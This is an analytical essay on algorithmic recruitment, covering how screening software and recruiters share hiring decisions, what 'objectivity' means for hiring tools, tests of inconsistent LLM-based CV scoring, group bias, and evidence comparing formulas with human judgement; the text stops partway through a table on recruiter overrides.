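# Human decision-making in algorithmic recruitment: the conflict with claims of objectivity and the ethical case for keeping people involved

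## How a hiring decision is divided between software and people

Algorithmic recruitment is the use of software to find, screen, score, rank or interview job applicants. Some of this software follows fixed rules written by people, such as requiring drivers to hold a licence, and some has learned from data about earlier applicants and employees. Employers adopt it mainly because they receive more applications than their staff have time to read, and partly because they expect a program to judge more objectively than a person would. Hunkenschroer and Kriebitz (2022) observed in *Is AI recruiting (un)ethical?* that many vendors advertise their tools as less biased and fairer, and that such tools have a good reputation among practitioners because of a widespread belief that learning algorithms are objective. Few employers leave a hiring decision entirely to software, though, and the division between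 people and programs varies considerably from one employer to the next.

### The stages of hiring and the software at each

*Algorithmic Hiring in Practice* (Li, Lassiter and colleagues, 2021), a study based on interviews with 15 recruiters and HR staff, treats hiring as a series of decision points with different people at each. The usual order is sourcing, screening, assessment, interview and offer, but the boundaries between these stages are loose. For example, *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, notes that an employer can use a program that extracts skills from CVs to find candidates or to screen them out.

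Sourcing means building a pool of candidates. Software drafts job advertisements, chooses where they appear, recommends vacancies to job seekers and ranks people for vacancies. On a professional network such as LinkedIn, a recruiter enters a query, a job posting or the profile of an ideal candidate and gets back a ranked list. One junior recruiter told Li and colleagues that she only had to type in a job title, and the program supplied the related terms she did not yet know.

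Screening narrows the pool of applicants. Most of it runs through an applicant tracking system (ATS), which is essentially a database of applications. FE News' *The ATS knowledge gap*, a release from a coaching firm, describes how these systems extract information from CVs, let recruiters search it and, at some employers, automatically check eligibility using the answers on the application form. Employers share no common score or rejection threshold. The crudest screen is the keyword filter, which passes only CVs that contain a given term.

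To produce a learned score, developers fit a model to past records so that it can predict some outcome from a new applicant's file. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes such a model in use at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. The model scores how well the text of a CV matches the text of a job advertisement, and recruiters see the CVs with the highest scores. Jobindex trained it on the positive or negative replies of candidates whom its recruiters had contacted. Jobindex does not know which of those candidates got the job, so the score reflects what candidates thought of a match and does not measure how well anyone later performed. What a learned score predicts depends on the records used to train the model. A large language model, the kind of general text program behind chatbots, can follow written instructions to summarise a CV or rate it against a job advertisement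 without any such records from the employer.

At the assessment stage, applicants complete questionnaires, work samples, games or recorded video answers. Some models convert a player's moves in a game into competency scores, according to Fabris and colleagues, while others measure how closely applicants resemble the firm's current employees. Models for recorded video use facial expressions, sentence length and tone of voice to infer personality and "hireability". The employer does not have to name the qualities it wants because, as Hunkenschroer and Kriebitz explain, an algorithm can analyse data on a company's best current performers and identify which characteristics are associated with good performance.

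Until recently, applicants could count on meeting a person at the interview. Chatbots took over scheduling and the first questions about minimum requirements, and AI interviewers now conduct whole spoken interviews. Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, has bought a company that makes an AI interviewer. *CEO of the top-rated hiring platform says the job market is so bad* (Royle, 2026) reports that Greenhouse's chief executive, Daniel Chait, wants to give every applicant an AI interview and drop CV screening altogether. For applicants, this can mean going a long time without dealing with a person. Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin student in UK says AI hiring led to over 100 job rejections* relays a BBC interview with a London student who described rejections within two minutes of applying, and video interviews in which she answered questions for almost 20 minutes while looking at herself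 on a screen.

At the offer stage, software can run background checks and estimate how likely a candidate is to accept a given salary and package. The next screening model then learns from records of earlier hires to predict who will stay and who will leave, so the judgements of past managers affect the scores of future applicants.

### What the people do

Kaya and Bogers take three terms from Methnani and colleagues to describe how involved a person is in an automated process. With a human in the loop, a person takes part in each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself while a person watches and steps in when something looks wrong, as with industrial robots. With the human out of the loop, the system acts alone. The standard example is collision detection, where people react too slowly.

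The phrases leave open what the person does, and in hiring there are at least four different jobs. One is to decide, before any application arrives, which requirements count and how much weight each carries in the score. The person who does this affects every applicant without looking at any particular one. Recruiters say in IT Brew's *How to ensure AI tools aren't filtering out good IT candidates* that these settings need constant upkeep. West Monroe, a consultancy, spent six months running a sourcing tool from the vendor Gem alongside its own manual selection. It found that the tool left out candidates whom West Monroe's reviewers preferred, and worked with Gem to change the algorithm.

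A reviewer, by contrast, sees an applicant's file and score and may override the score, departing from the recommendation in that one case. Whoever makes the final choice, often the manager of the team with the vacancy, picks from the people who reached the interview. Someone may also handle complaints, but only after a rejection and only for applicants who object. An employer with just one of these four roles can truthfully say that people take part in its hiring, but the law requires more than a person's presence somewhere in the process.

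### One vacancy with 1,000 applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply for one job. A program scores every file and shows a recruiter the top 100. The recruiter reads those and picks ten people to interview, and the manager hires one of them. At three minutes a file, this reading takes five hours. Reading all 1,000 files would take 50 hours, which is more than a normal working week.

Of the 999 people who did not get the job, the manager turned down nine, the recruiter turned down 90, and the remaining 900 were rejected on their scores alone. The same process therefore had a human in the loop for only 100 of the applicants.

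A recruiter who sees only the 100 highest-scoring applicants out of 1,000 can correct scores that are too high but not scores that are too low. If a weak applicant reaches the top 100, the recruiter may notice the thin experience and set the file aside, but the recruiter never sees a strong applicant ranked 640th. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 would do the job very well and that the program places 14 of them in the top 100. Even a recruiter with perfect judgement can choose only among those 14 and has no sign that the other six applied. Worse, a list with 14 excellent candidates makes the program look good, even if all six of the others had a gap in their CVs from caring for a child.

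In principle, people in the other roles can affect applicants further down the list. Whoever sets the criteria could change how the program treats such gaps and so move all six up the list, but only if somebody has noticed the problem. Whoever hears complaints could reopen the file of the applicant ranked 640th, but only if that applicant suspects a mistake and has a way to report it. The cutoff of 100 is also one of the criteria. It reflects the recruiter's workload, since reviewing 200 files would take five more hours, and the 101st applicant may be as good as the 100th.

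Ranking candidates does not necessarily exclude any of them. Recruiters at Jobindex may ignore the recommended list and search the full database of more than 180,000 CVs, and on average they view about 106 CVs for each job. Candidates are excluded when a cutoff is added, which tends to happen gradually. An opinion piece in the trade magazine Chief Talent Officer distinguishes four levels of influence, in which a tool assists a person, informs a decision, recommends an outcome, or determines one unless somebody steps in. It describes a tool that begins by summarising CVs and then starts to rank them. Because there are so many applications, somebody limits the view to the top quarter. Later somebody links that cutoff to automatic rejection emails, and the software ends up rejecting people without anyone having decided that it should. The piece also cites a 2022 survey in which 64% of HR professionals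 said their tools automatically filtered out unqualified applicants.

### How common this is

Recent surveys differ widely on how many employers use AI in hiring, largely because they count different things. SHRM, the American association of HR professionals, polled its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 39% of organisations used AI in HR, as did 60% of those with at least 5,000 employees; 27% used it in recruiting. SHRM says the most common uses in recruiting are writing job postings, screening and matching CVs, and scheduling interviews. Of 155 British graduate employers surveyed by the Institute of Student Employers, only 16% used AI in recruitment and another 29% planned to within a year, according to *AI use in CVs and interviews challenges recruiters' efforts to assess candidates* (2026).

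Vendors report higher figures. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports that about 80% of hiring managers use AI, according to a survey by Resume Genius, which sells tools for writing CVs. That presumably includes managers who only use it to schedule interviews. Two smaller figures from the survey better show who decides: 19% said that AI screens out some candidates by rules that people set, and 6% said that it can advance or reject candidates with limited human review. Axios' *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn't* (2026) cites a Greenhouse figure that about 63% of US applicants have had an interview with an AI system. Greenhouse sells such a system, so its figure calls for some caution. It is still compatible with SHRM's 27%, since a person who applies to dozens of employers needs to meet only one that uses the technology.

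The sources agree more closely on the volume of applications. Ashby, another vendor, told Axios that recruiters process about 291 applications per hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021. HR Dive reports that the vendor Employ counted 257.6 per job in 2025, up from 207.2 the year before, and Royle gives Greenhouse's current average as about 254. All three figures describe the vendors' own customers, not the labour market as a whole. The Institute of Student Employers, which does not sell software, found 141 applications per graduate position in 2025–26, according to Times Higher Education's *Employers cut student work experience roles as demand rises*. Gem's *Benchmarks Report 2026* (2026) found that 0.5% of applicants, or one in 200, are hired. A rate of one in 1,000 is therefore lower than average, but it is plausible, since a recruiter at the cybersecurity company Huntress told IT Brew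 that she receives between 600 and more than 2,000 applications per role.

Applicants also use software. FE News' *AI fears drive more students and graduates to make high-volume job applications* reports that in a survey of 5,000 British students and graduates by the education body Jisc, 73% had used AI at some point when applying. The share who had sent more than 100 applications rose from 8% to 13% in a year. Employers have more reason to use software when applicants do, and vice versa.

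### Two questions about the person's part

Because of the 50 hours, the employer with 1,000 applicants will not give up the program. The purpose of the recruiter's five hours still needs explaining, and it raises two questions.

Whether human intervention defeats the purpose of the algorithm depends on why the employer bought it. An employer who wanted to save time still saves 45 hours, even if the recruiter can override any score in the top 100. But if the employer bought the program because software is supposed to be more objective than people, each override seems to bring back the kind of judgement that the software was meant to replace. A rule that requires a person to take part also suggests that the software's greater objectivity was doubtful from the start. How serious this problem is depends on what "objective" means, and people use the word for several different properties of a hiring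 tool.

The other question is whether ethics requires a person to take part anyway. One could argue for this on instrumental grounds, which concern results. For example, the recruiter might catch mistakes, hire better people, or be less unfair to some group of applicants than the score is. A non-instrumental argument is that a person's involvement has value apart from its results, for instance because employers owe applicants the consideration of another human being.

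The instrumental and non-instrumental cases for keeping a recruiter differ when the results are bad. If an employer follows its hires for some years and finds that the recruiter's overrides made them slightly worse on average and no fairer, the instrumental case for that recruiter becomes very weak. The non-instrumental case survives, but its defender now has to say how much worse hiring may get before keeping the recruiter is no longer justified. An appeal to candidates' feelings can belong to either case. Axios reports Greenhouse data in which 38% of candidates had walked away from a job because it included an AI interview. An employer who brings back human interviewers to keep those candidates has an instrumental reason, even if the candidates left on principle.

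Hunkenschroer and Kriebitz ask whether AI recruiting inherently conflicts with human rights or does so only when an employer does it badly. They conclude that there is no inherent conflict. If they are right, automated hiring does not always violate somebody's rights. Human involvement in hiring could still have value of its own, since a practice can respect every right and still lack something worth keeping.

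## What it means to call a hiring algorithm objective

Barb Hyman, founder of the hiring-software vendor Sapia.ai, argues in City AM's *The Debate* that AI makes hiring more consistent by assessing every candidate "against the same objective criteria". This combines the claim that every applicant faces the same criteria with the claim that those criteria are objective, which might mean that they predict good work, reflect nobody's personal taste, or treat men and women equally. An employer can apply the same criteria to everyone and still fail on all three counts.

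### Five properties with one name

The philosopher of science Heather Douglas distinguished eight senses in which people call a claim objective in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity* (2004), and argued that none of them reduces to the others. Five properties matter most for hiring.

Procedural consistency means that the same information about an applicant always yields the same result. Predictive validity is how closely selection scores match later job performance, which researchers usually state as a correlation. Independence from the evaluator's preferences means that the result would stay the same if someone with different likes and dislikes were in charge. A process is free of group bias if it does not disadvantage applicants because of their sex, race, age or disability, although people disagree about how to measure this. Openness to criticism means that others can examine the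 grounds for a decision, object to them and get mistakes corrected.

A tool can have one of these properties and lack the others. A program that rejects everyone whose surname begins with a letter after M is consistent but presumably useless for predicting performance. If a company's founder likes rowers, a programmer can add ten points to every rower's score, and the software will then apply the founder's taste consistently to every applicant. A model might also predict performance well while its vendor keeps its workings secret.

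Consistency nevertheless gets most of the attention, probably because people have long associated objectivity with keeping human judgement out. In *Objectivity* (2007), the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison trace this idea to the nineteenth century, when makers of scientific atlases began to distrust their own habit of tidying up what they drew. The British physicist Arthur Worthington drew the splashes of falling drops as symmetrical for years before photographs showed him how irregular they were. Daston and Galison use the term mechanical objectivity for the new ideal of letting an instrument or a fixed procedure produce the result. But photographs also recorded quirks of the specimen and the equipment, and scientists in the twentieth century came to rely more on trained experts to interpret them.

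Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that experts turn to numerical rules mainly when outsiders distrust them. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, refined its cost-benefit analysis under attack from railways, utility companies and rival agencies. An HR department similarly has to justify rejections to applicants, managers and occasionally a court, and a score is easier to defend than a hunch. Employers therefore have a reason to want scores even if scores predict no better than hunches.

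A fixed scoring rule is mechanically objective in Daston and Galison's sense, because nobody intervenes between the applicant's file and the score, although people did intervene earlier when they designed the rule.

### Human choices before the first score

*Hiring Algorithms* (van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2019) documents these choices in detail, based on seven months of observing graduate recruitment at a large European multinational, called MultiCo in the paper. More than 10,000 people a year applied for its 100 trainee places. The HR team already trained managers to notice unconscious bias and hid CVs from assessors. It then bought games and video analysis from a vendor that promised to "eliminate bias and guarantee objective and role-specific evaluations".

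Somebody first had to decide what a good employee is. MultiCo chose to look for people like its current top performers. It could instead have looked for people who learn quickly, or who have abilities its workforce lacked. No current employee could have served as an example of those abilities.

Before a model can use the idea of a good employee, developers must choose a recorded outcome to stand in for it. MultiCo used performance appraisal scores. Another common choice is how long people stay, according to Fabris and colleagues. Each record has its own distortions. In *Algorithmic inclusion*, Kelan (2023) points out that a manager who is biased against women may give them lower performance scores.

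The developers also need labelled examples, and the labels they treat as data are people's recorded opinions. At MultiCo, the examples were 40 employees whose appraisals put them among the top performers. More than 350 people from the graduate traineeship process completed the same games and video questions for comparison. For other tools, people watch recordings and mark which candidates display a given trait. Kelan notes that the outcome depends on whether these raters are gig workers or trained psychologists.

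Choosing the features, the information the model may use, determines what can count in an applicant's favour. MultiCo's vendor offered to assess over 150 skills and traits, such as assertiveness and the ability to switch between tasks. A graduate who had run a food bank would get no credit for it in a game about memorising figures. The algorithm compared each candidate's traits with those of the top performers and reported the match as a percentage.

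Finally, somebody had to set the cut-off. MultiCo's data scientists calculated a threshold from the pilot, and the HR team meant to apply it to everyone for consistency. But the German management programme had so many applicants that recruiters could insist on a match of 85%, while the British supply programme could not fill its places at that level. Recruiters began to adjust the threshold for each programme and to let through people who had missed it by a point. The HR manager worried that this was unfair and asked the data scientists for thresholds that would differ between programmes but stay fixed for the whole recruitment cycle. Under such a system, two people with identical results can get different answers, depending on how many others applied to their programme.

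The pilot also shows how easily people overlook these choices. Assessors had tended to pick extraverted candidates, whereas the top performers were less extraverted than the average employee. HR managers concluded that the assessors were biased and repeated the finding at every final selection panel. But "top performer" meant someone with high appraisal scores, which presumably came from managers. The pilot had found that two groups at MultiCo favoured different personalities, and it provided no independent reason to trust the appraisals over the assessors.

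### Two applicants and two outcomes

Suppose an employer has one interview slot and two applicants, Ada and Ben. It holds records of past hires, and a developer uses them to fit two simple models. One predicts how many months a person will stay:

months = 40 − (4 × number of employers in the past six years) − (0.2 × minutes of commuting)

The other predicts the rating from 1 to 5 that a manager will give after a year:

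rating = 1 + (0.04 × score on a work sample)

| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Work sample, out of 100 | 90 | 65 |
| Employers in the past six years | 4 | 1 |
| Commute in minutes | 70 | 15 |
| Predicted stay in months | 10 | 33 |
| Predicted manager's rating | 4.6 | 3.6 |

A model that predicts ratings ranks Ada first, while one that predicts length of stay ranks Ben first. Neither model contains an error, each gives consistent results, and both might fit the past records equally well. The person who chose which outcome to predict therefore decided who gets the interview, possibly months before either candidate applied.

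The employer could combine the two predictions, but it would have to decide how many months of service one rating point is worth. Ben's expected stay is 23 months longer and Ada's expected rating is one point higher, so they tie if a point is worth 23 months. An employer that would give up more than about half a rating point for an extra year of service should prefer Ben. The employer can use records of replacement costs to help set this value, but it also depends on what the employer is trying to achieve.

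The outcome a model predicts also affects which groups do well. Kelan observes that women are more likely to take career breaks and work part-time, so a model trained to predict who will stay may put them at a disadvantage. Fabris and colleagues note that discrimination has shaped where people live and which areas have good transport, so rewarding short commutes can favour some ethnic groups. If Ada's long commute results from such discrimination, the stay model counts it against her, although nobody intended that.

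People choose what a hiring model predicts, but that doesn't make its scores arbitrary. Douglas distinguishes between keeping values out altogether and refusing to let them take the place of evidence. The choice to predict length of stay depends on the employer's values. After that, whether Ben stays for 33 months is a question of fact, and wanting him to stay is no evidence that he will. A hiring model can be objective in the limited sense that values don't replace evidence, but no model can be free of values altogether.

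### The same CV submitted ten times

Consistency should be the easiest of the five properties for software to achieve. The formulas for Ada and Ben are consistent because the same inputs always produce the same result. A tool that uses a large language model to rate CVs may rate the same CV differently each time, since these models normally generate their words partly at random.

The campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026 for *Humanless Resources?* (2026). According to its *Technical Annex* (2026), two staff members each wrote a plain CV based on their real careers. One applied to ten identical listings for a legal officer and the other to ten identical listings for a technologist. On Talenteria, the legal officer's scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10, and the technologist's from 1.9 to 3.3. Manatal's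 scores for these CVs varied less, and eight of the ten technologist applications received a match of 28%. But when the technologist submitted a CV written by ChatGPT, Manatal scored it at 55% once and 78% another time.

Differences of this size can decide an application. The testers later set Talenteria to reject applications scoring below 6 and move higher-scoring ones on to interview. Under that rule, the legal officer's earlier scores would have led to rejection at two of the ten listings and an interview at the rest, even though the CV was the same. The cut-off also worked unreliably. Several technologist applications scored 2.83, but Talenteria put only two of them in the rejected folder. In Talenteria's AI video interviews, the legal officer gave the same scripted answers each time and received scores from 4.9 to 6.0.

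These were small tests of free trial versions of two products, at least one of which has since changed. Talenteria (2026) replied that it had moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation of models to the GPT-5 family, had tied its scoring more closely to each job description, and now lets recruiters override the score. Manatal did not reply. Talenteria also argued that recruitment is "not a purely mechanical exercise" and that qualified human reviewers may weigh the same CV differently. That is true, and because Privacy International did not send its CVs to ten recruiters, its tests cannot show whether people or software vary more. But Talenteria also promotes AI as a way to apply the same criteria to all candidates where different recruiters would not, and a buyer who wants the software for that reason gains little if it varies in the way recruiters do.

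Greater consistency would not have made all the results sensible, because a program can consistently reward the wrong thing, such as terms that match the job description. The ChatGPT CVs scored higher than the human ones on both platforms, even though one of them contained the placeholder "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]" where a qualification belonged. Talenteria's explanation is that a CV tailored to a job description contains more matching terms.

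### Prediction and preference

To find out whether scores have predictive validity, an employer has to check how the people it hired perform. This proved difficult at MultiCo, where data scientists reported that human assessors had turned down candidates with match scores as high as 92%. The HR manager wondered whether the algorithm worked, while the manager of the data team wondered whether the assessors were judging candidates well. In another case, recruiters noticed that they had made an offer to a man whom the algorithm would have rejected. Neither case could show whether the algorithm or the assessors were more accurate, because an offer records only what assessors thought of a candidate, and there is no record of how rejected candidates would have performed. Kelan mentions this as a general weakness of HR data. Other research suggests that fixed rules tend to predict performance better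 than people do, but that research covers rules that have been checked, so it is not evidence that an unchecked product works.

The information that goes into a score also limits how well the score can predict performance. Lucy Standing, a psychologist who argues against Hyman in City AM, puts the correlation between CV screening and later performance at around 0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. She does not name the research. If the figure is roughly right, even perfectly consistent CV screening would predict performance very poorly.

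Software does better on independence, at least from the person reviewing a file. At one MultiCo panel, a manager admitted that he had dismissed a candidate as soon as the man walked in, because of how he walked and spoke. A game score does not depend on which manager is in the room, but it does depend on the employer's preferences, which the designers built into the outcome and the features. The definition of a top performer affected everyone the algorithm scored, not just one candidate, as the manager's reaction did. Some of MultiCo's managers complained that the system would end up "cloning people", so they looked in interviews for qualities that the games did not measure.

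### Taking sex and race out of the data

The best-known case of group bias in hiring software is a tool for rating CVs that Amazon had abandoned by 2018, according to Reuters. Its developers had used past CVs, largely from men, to define the ideal employee. Kelan recounts that the program then disadvantaged CVs that mentioned "women", for example where an applicant had taken women's studies. Such words revealed an applicant's sex even without a field for it. Fabris and colleagues call this kind of information a proxy. Other examples they give are a voice in a video and the languages on a CV.

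Vendors nevertheless advertise that their tools are blind to sex and race. Drage and Mackereth (2022), in *Does AI Debias Recruitment?*, examined the websites and white papers of three companies, HireVue, Retorio and myInterview, along with material from some others. Retorio described its models as "blind to age, gender, or skin color". Censia offered an anonymous mode that recruiters could switch on and off. Drage and Mackereth object that this treats sex and race as removable labels. In their view, these are systems of power that shape a person's education, career and manner, as well as how observers interpret that manner, and all of those effects remain in the file after the label is deleted.

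Drage and Mackereth also deny that video tools simply detect traits that candidates already have. The employer tells the vendor what a good employee is like, the tool looks for signs of it, and candidates learn to produce those signs. Their most concrete evidence comes from journalists at Bavarian Broadcasting, who tested one such tool, Retorio, in 2021. An actor's score for conscientiousness fell when she put on glasses, and another test subject's score rose sharply when a bookshelf was added to the background. Drage and Mackereth accept that these results did not prove racial bias, but the results count heavily against the claim that the tool measured a stable quality of the person.

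Drage and Mackereth's criticism of deletion is convincing, and the Amazon case supports it. It has less force against another method Retorio also described, which is to compare groups' average scores and adjust the model if they differ. Developers using that method must know, rather than ignore, who belongs to which group, and must judge which differences are unfair. Drage and Mackereth could answer that equal averages on a questionable trait do not make the trait worth measuring. They studied marketing material, not the tools' results, so they show that the vendors' reasoning is poor but not how often the tools put any group at a disadvantage.

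Asharq Al-Awsat's *تحيّزات خفية في أنظمة الذكاء الاصطناعي لفرز طلبات التوظيف* reports that researchers analysed more than 4.1 million applications to 1,746 jobs, all of which used game-based tests from a single vendor. The tests did not use demographic information. The researchers applied the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb under which a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The combined figures raised no clear concern, but when the jobs were examined separately, the algorithm had an adverse effect on Black applicants in 10.62% of them. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those jobs.

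Overall recommendation rates can hide differences between groups within each job, because those differences can cancel out. Suppose a tool recommends 60% of one group and 40% of another for one job, and the reverse for a second job with the same number of applicants from each group. Both groups have an overall rate of 50%, but each job fails the four-fifths test. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise equal overall rates even though the two groups had unequal chances at both jobs.

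### Who can inspect the score

That study also illustrates the best argument for algorithms. The researchers could rerun the vendor's models to simulate what would have happened if people had applied for more jobs, which nobody can do with a recruiter.

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues develop this argument in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). A recruiter who discriminates may conceal it or may not know it, so asking for reasons settles little. Experiments with matched CVs can show that employers as a whole respond less often to Black applicants, but they can rarely show why a particular recruiter rejected a particular person. With an algorithm, an investigator can look up which outcome the developers chose, examine the training data, and submit the same file again with one detail changed. If this reveals a problem, the developers can correct it for every later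 applicant. This case for algorithms rests partly on human design choices, because people building a model have to make explicit what a recruiter can leave vague. Someone had to specify "length of stay" before the model could rank Ben first, and Ada's lawyer can challenge that choice.

Privacy International's tests support the argument, although their conclusion is critical. Its staff found the inconsistency by submitting the same CV repeatedly. This would hardly work on a recruiter, who would recognise the CV by the second or third time. Recruiters who disagree can at least explain their reasoning, as Privacy International says, though the explanation they give afterwards may not be the real reason for their decision.

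The people around the software determine whether these advantages are used. Helen Longino argues in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that objectivity belongs to a community's practices and not to a single mind or method. A community is objective to the extent that it has recognised places for criticism and standards that critics can appeal to, changes its views in response, and hears qualified critics as equals. By that test, an algorithm that nobody outside the vendor can examine is no more objective than a recruiter.

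Outsiders often cannot check how a hiring algorithm works, because developers usually own the code. Fernandez Cruz (2024), in *How Process Experts Enable and Constrain Fairness in AI-Driven Hiring*, notes that recruiters have no access to it and have to form their own theories about why the tool ranks people as it does. Applicants know even less. City AM mentions a lawsuit that accuses the hiring platform Eightfold of compiling reports for screening applicants without their knowledge, which would leave them unable to object.

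Access to a hiring tool is not always enough to explain its scores. Manatal and Talenteria both supplied written summaries of each candidate, but these varied between identical applications and did not show how the software had reached its score. When Privacy International's testers added a requirement for one of the United Nations languages to a Manatal listing, a candidate's match rose from 60% to 70%, although the CV named no language qualification. A reader of Ada's formula can see which term kept her from getting an interview. An investigator can run the same file through a large language model many times and measure how the scores vary, but the model has no such term to inspect.

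Rerunning an old decision also requires the software that made it. Talenteria releases a new version about once a month, so an applicant who complains in June about a rejection in March depends on someone having kept the March version and the employer's settings from that time.

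## The argument that human intervention undoes the algorithm's advantage

An employer that buys a scoring program because it expects better judgements than its recruiters make has an obvious reason to stop recruiters from changing the scores. The practical version of this argument runs as follows:

1. Given the same information about applicants, a fixed rule predicts their later performance better than people do.
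2. People who may override the rule will do so selectively, following it in most cases and departing from it in those that strike them as special.
3. Selective overrides make the results less accurate and less consistent.
4. Accuracy and consistency were the employer's reasons for using the rule.
5. Therefore, letting people override the rule defeats the purpose of having it.

A separate argument is that employers or lawmakers who require a person to check each result concede that the algorithm is not objective, because an objective algorithm would not need the check. This concession argument would apply even to a reviewer who never changed a score. It is in tension with the practical argument, which depends on the algorithm being better than the reviewer, while the conclusion of the concession argument is that this superiority was doubtful all along.

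### Fixed rules against expert judgement

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether a trained person or a formula makes better predictions. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) sets out his conditions for the comparison: a small number of possible outcomes, data that a machine can process, and the same data for both sides. Meehl left open-ended questions to the experts. In recruitment, "Will this applicant still be here in a year?" meets his conditions, but "What would she bring to the team?" is open-ended.

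In the earliest study Meehl found, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about prisoners, such as whether a man had ever held a job, and totalled one point for each favourable fact. He compared these totals with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists for men who had appeared before the Illinois Parole Board. Forecasts that a man would keep to his parole were right 85% and 80% of the time for the two psychiatrists, and 86% of the time for Burgess's totals. Forecasts of a violation were right 30% and 51% of the time for the psychiatrists, and 51% of the time for the totals. Simple addition did at least as well as both psychiatrists, and it produced a forecast for every man, whereas the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

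Later reviews found the same pattern across many fields. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues combined studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. By Recht's count of their 136 comparisons, formulas were clearly ahead in 46%, people were clearly ahead in fewer than 6%, and the two were within about five percentage points of each other in 48%. This is stronger evidence that people rarely beat formulas than that formulas beat people. When the two are about equally accurate, an employer might still prefer the formula because it costs less.

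The main evidence on hiring is *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, a 2013 meta-analysis by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues. It compares combining several pieces of information by a rule fixed in advance (mechanical combination) with combining them in one's head (holistic judgement). The 17 studies covered 25 samples of employees and students. Experts judged the candidates individually or in group meetings, and they always had all the information the formula used. The table shows each method's average correlation with five later outcomes.

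| Outcome | Mechanical combination | Holistic judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Advancement at work | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in training | .31 | .16 |
| Grade point average | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic results | .47 | .46 |

Kuncel and colleagues estimate that an employer hiring 30% of its applicants loses about a quarter of the benefit of selection by combining the information holistically rather than with a formula. The formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples, including all nine that measured job performance, but the size of its advantage is less certain. Weighting the nine correlations listed for job performance by sample size gives about .38 for the formula, not .44, which would reduce its lead over the experts from more than a half to a third. A formula also tends to fit the people used to develop it better than it fits the next group.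 When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for this, the formula's lead disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though people did not overtake it on either.

Inconsistency explains much of the experts' disadvantage. An assessor may give great weight to work history for one candidate and to personality for the next. To test whether these shifts reflect insight, researchers have fitted a formula to an expert's own past judgements, which captures how that expert weighs the evidence on average. Kuncel and colleagues report that these formulas consistently predict better than the experts themselves. Since the formula contains only the expert's usual weights, the case-by-case shifts must have made the expert's predictions worse overall.

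The weights do not have to be especially good, either. Kuncel and colleagues cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who showed in 1979 that a weighted sum keeps most of its predictive power when the weights change, unless some of them switch from positive to negative. In Dawes's 1971 study of university admissions, a formula using ability, past achievement and the quality of the applicant's previous institution correlated .40 with later achievement. The admissions committee's average rating correlated only .19, though that figure comes from just 23 students.

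The premise that rules predict better is therefore well supported for rules that combine relevant information consistently, but not necessarily for every product an employer can buy. A program that gives the same CV a different score each time, as Talenteria's did in Privacy International's tests, lacks the consistency that gave Burgess's and Dawes's formulas much of their advantage.

### What the older studies could not measure

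Many of the workplace studies measured performance by supervisors' ratings. Random error in these ratings makes both methods look less accurate than they are and shrinks the measured difference between them. Systematic error is a bigger problem because it can favor one method. If supervisors overrate people who talk confidently and the formula includes a test of confidence, the formula will look accurate because it predicts the supervisors' bias, while an assessor who wasn't swayed by confidence will appear to have made a mistake.

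Missing performance records for rejected applicants also distort the comparison. If an employer hired people based on its assessors' ratings, everyone in the sample has a fairly high rating, and the small differences that remain can explain little of the variation in job performance. The formula's scores played no part in those decisions, so they vary more, which would exaggerate the formula's lead. Kuncel and colleagues did not have the data to correct for this. They expect that the corrections would widen the gap, but this does not follow where the assessors' ratings decided who was hired.

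Researchers have occasionally been able to see how applicants rejected by a medical school performed elsewhere. Bhargava and Assadi (2024), in *Hiring, Algorithms, and Choice*, describe a 1981 study of applicants whom Yale's medical school had interviewed. It compared 24 whom Yale had accepted, but who studied elsewhere, with 27 students at the same schools whom Yale had rejected. The two groups' later performance did not differ significantly. This counts somewhat against the idea that interviewers were screening out people who would have failed, although samples this small can reveal only a large difference.

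Another limitation for the practical argument is that these studies mostly compare a formula working alone with experts working alone. A recruiter who reviews an algorithm's recommendations accepts most of them and changes a few, so showing that this arrangement does harm requires knowing which ones the recruiter changes.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known example of a justified override. A table of past behaviour shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put his chance of going close to zero, while the table still gives 90%.

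Meehl accepted that people can notice such exceptions and that the statistical methods of his day could not detect them. But he insisted that someone should count how often people are right about them. A clinician who frequently claims to have found an exception and is usually wrong should follow the statistical table.

The example is persuasive because the broken leg is easy to verify, almost decides the outcome and does not appear in the table. Some facts about applicants are like this. A candidate for a driving job may have lost her licence last week, or an applicant may have scored 12 out of 100 on an online test because the internet connection failed halfway through. But recruiters also override scores because a candidate seemed restless or reminded them of someone who did badly. They may feel just as certain then, though the evidence is far weaker.

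### Twenty overrides in 100 recommendations

Suppose an algorithm makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 70 of them right, and a recruiter overrides 20. Because there are only two possible answers, each override either corrects an error or introduces one.

| Wrong recommendations among the 20 | Corrected | Spoiled | Right out of 100 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 14 | 62 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 70 |
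| 12 | 12 | 8 | 74 |

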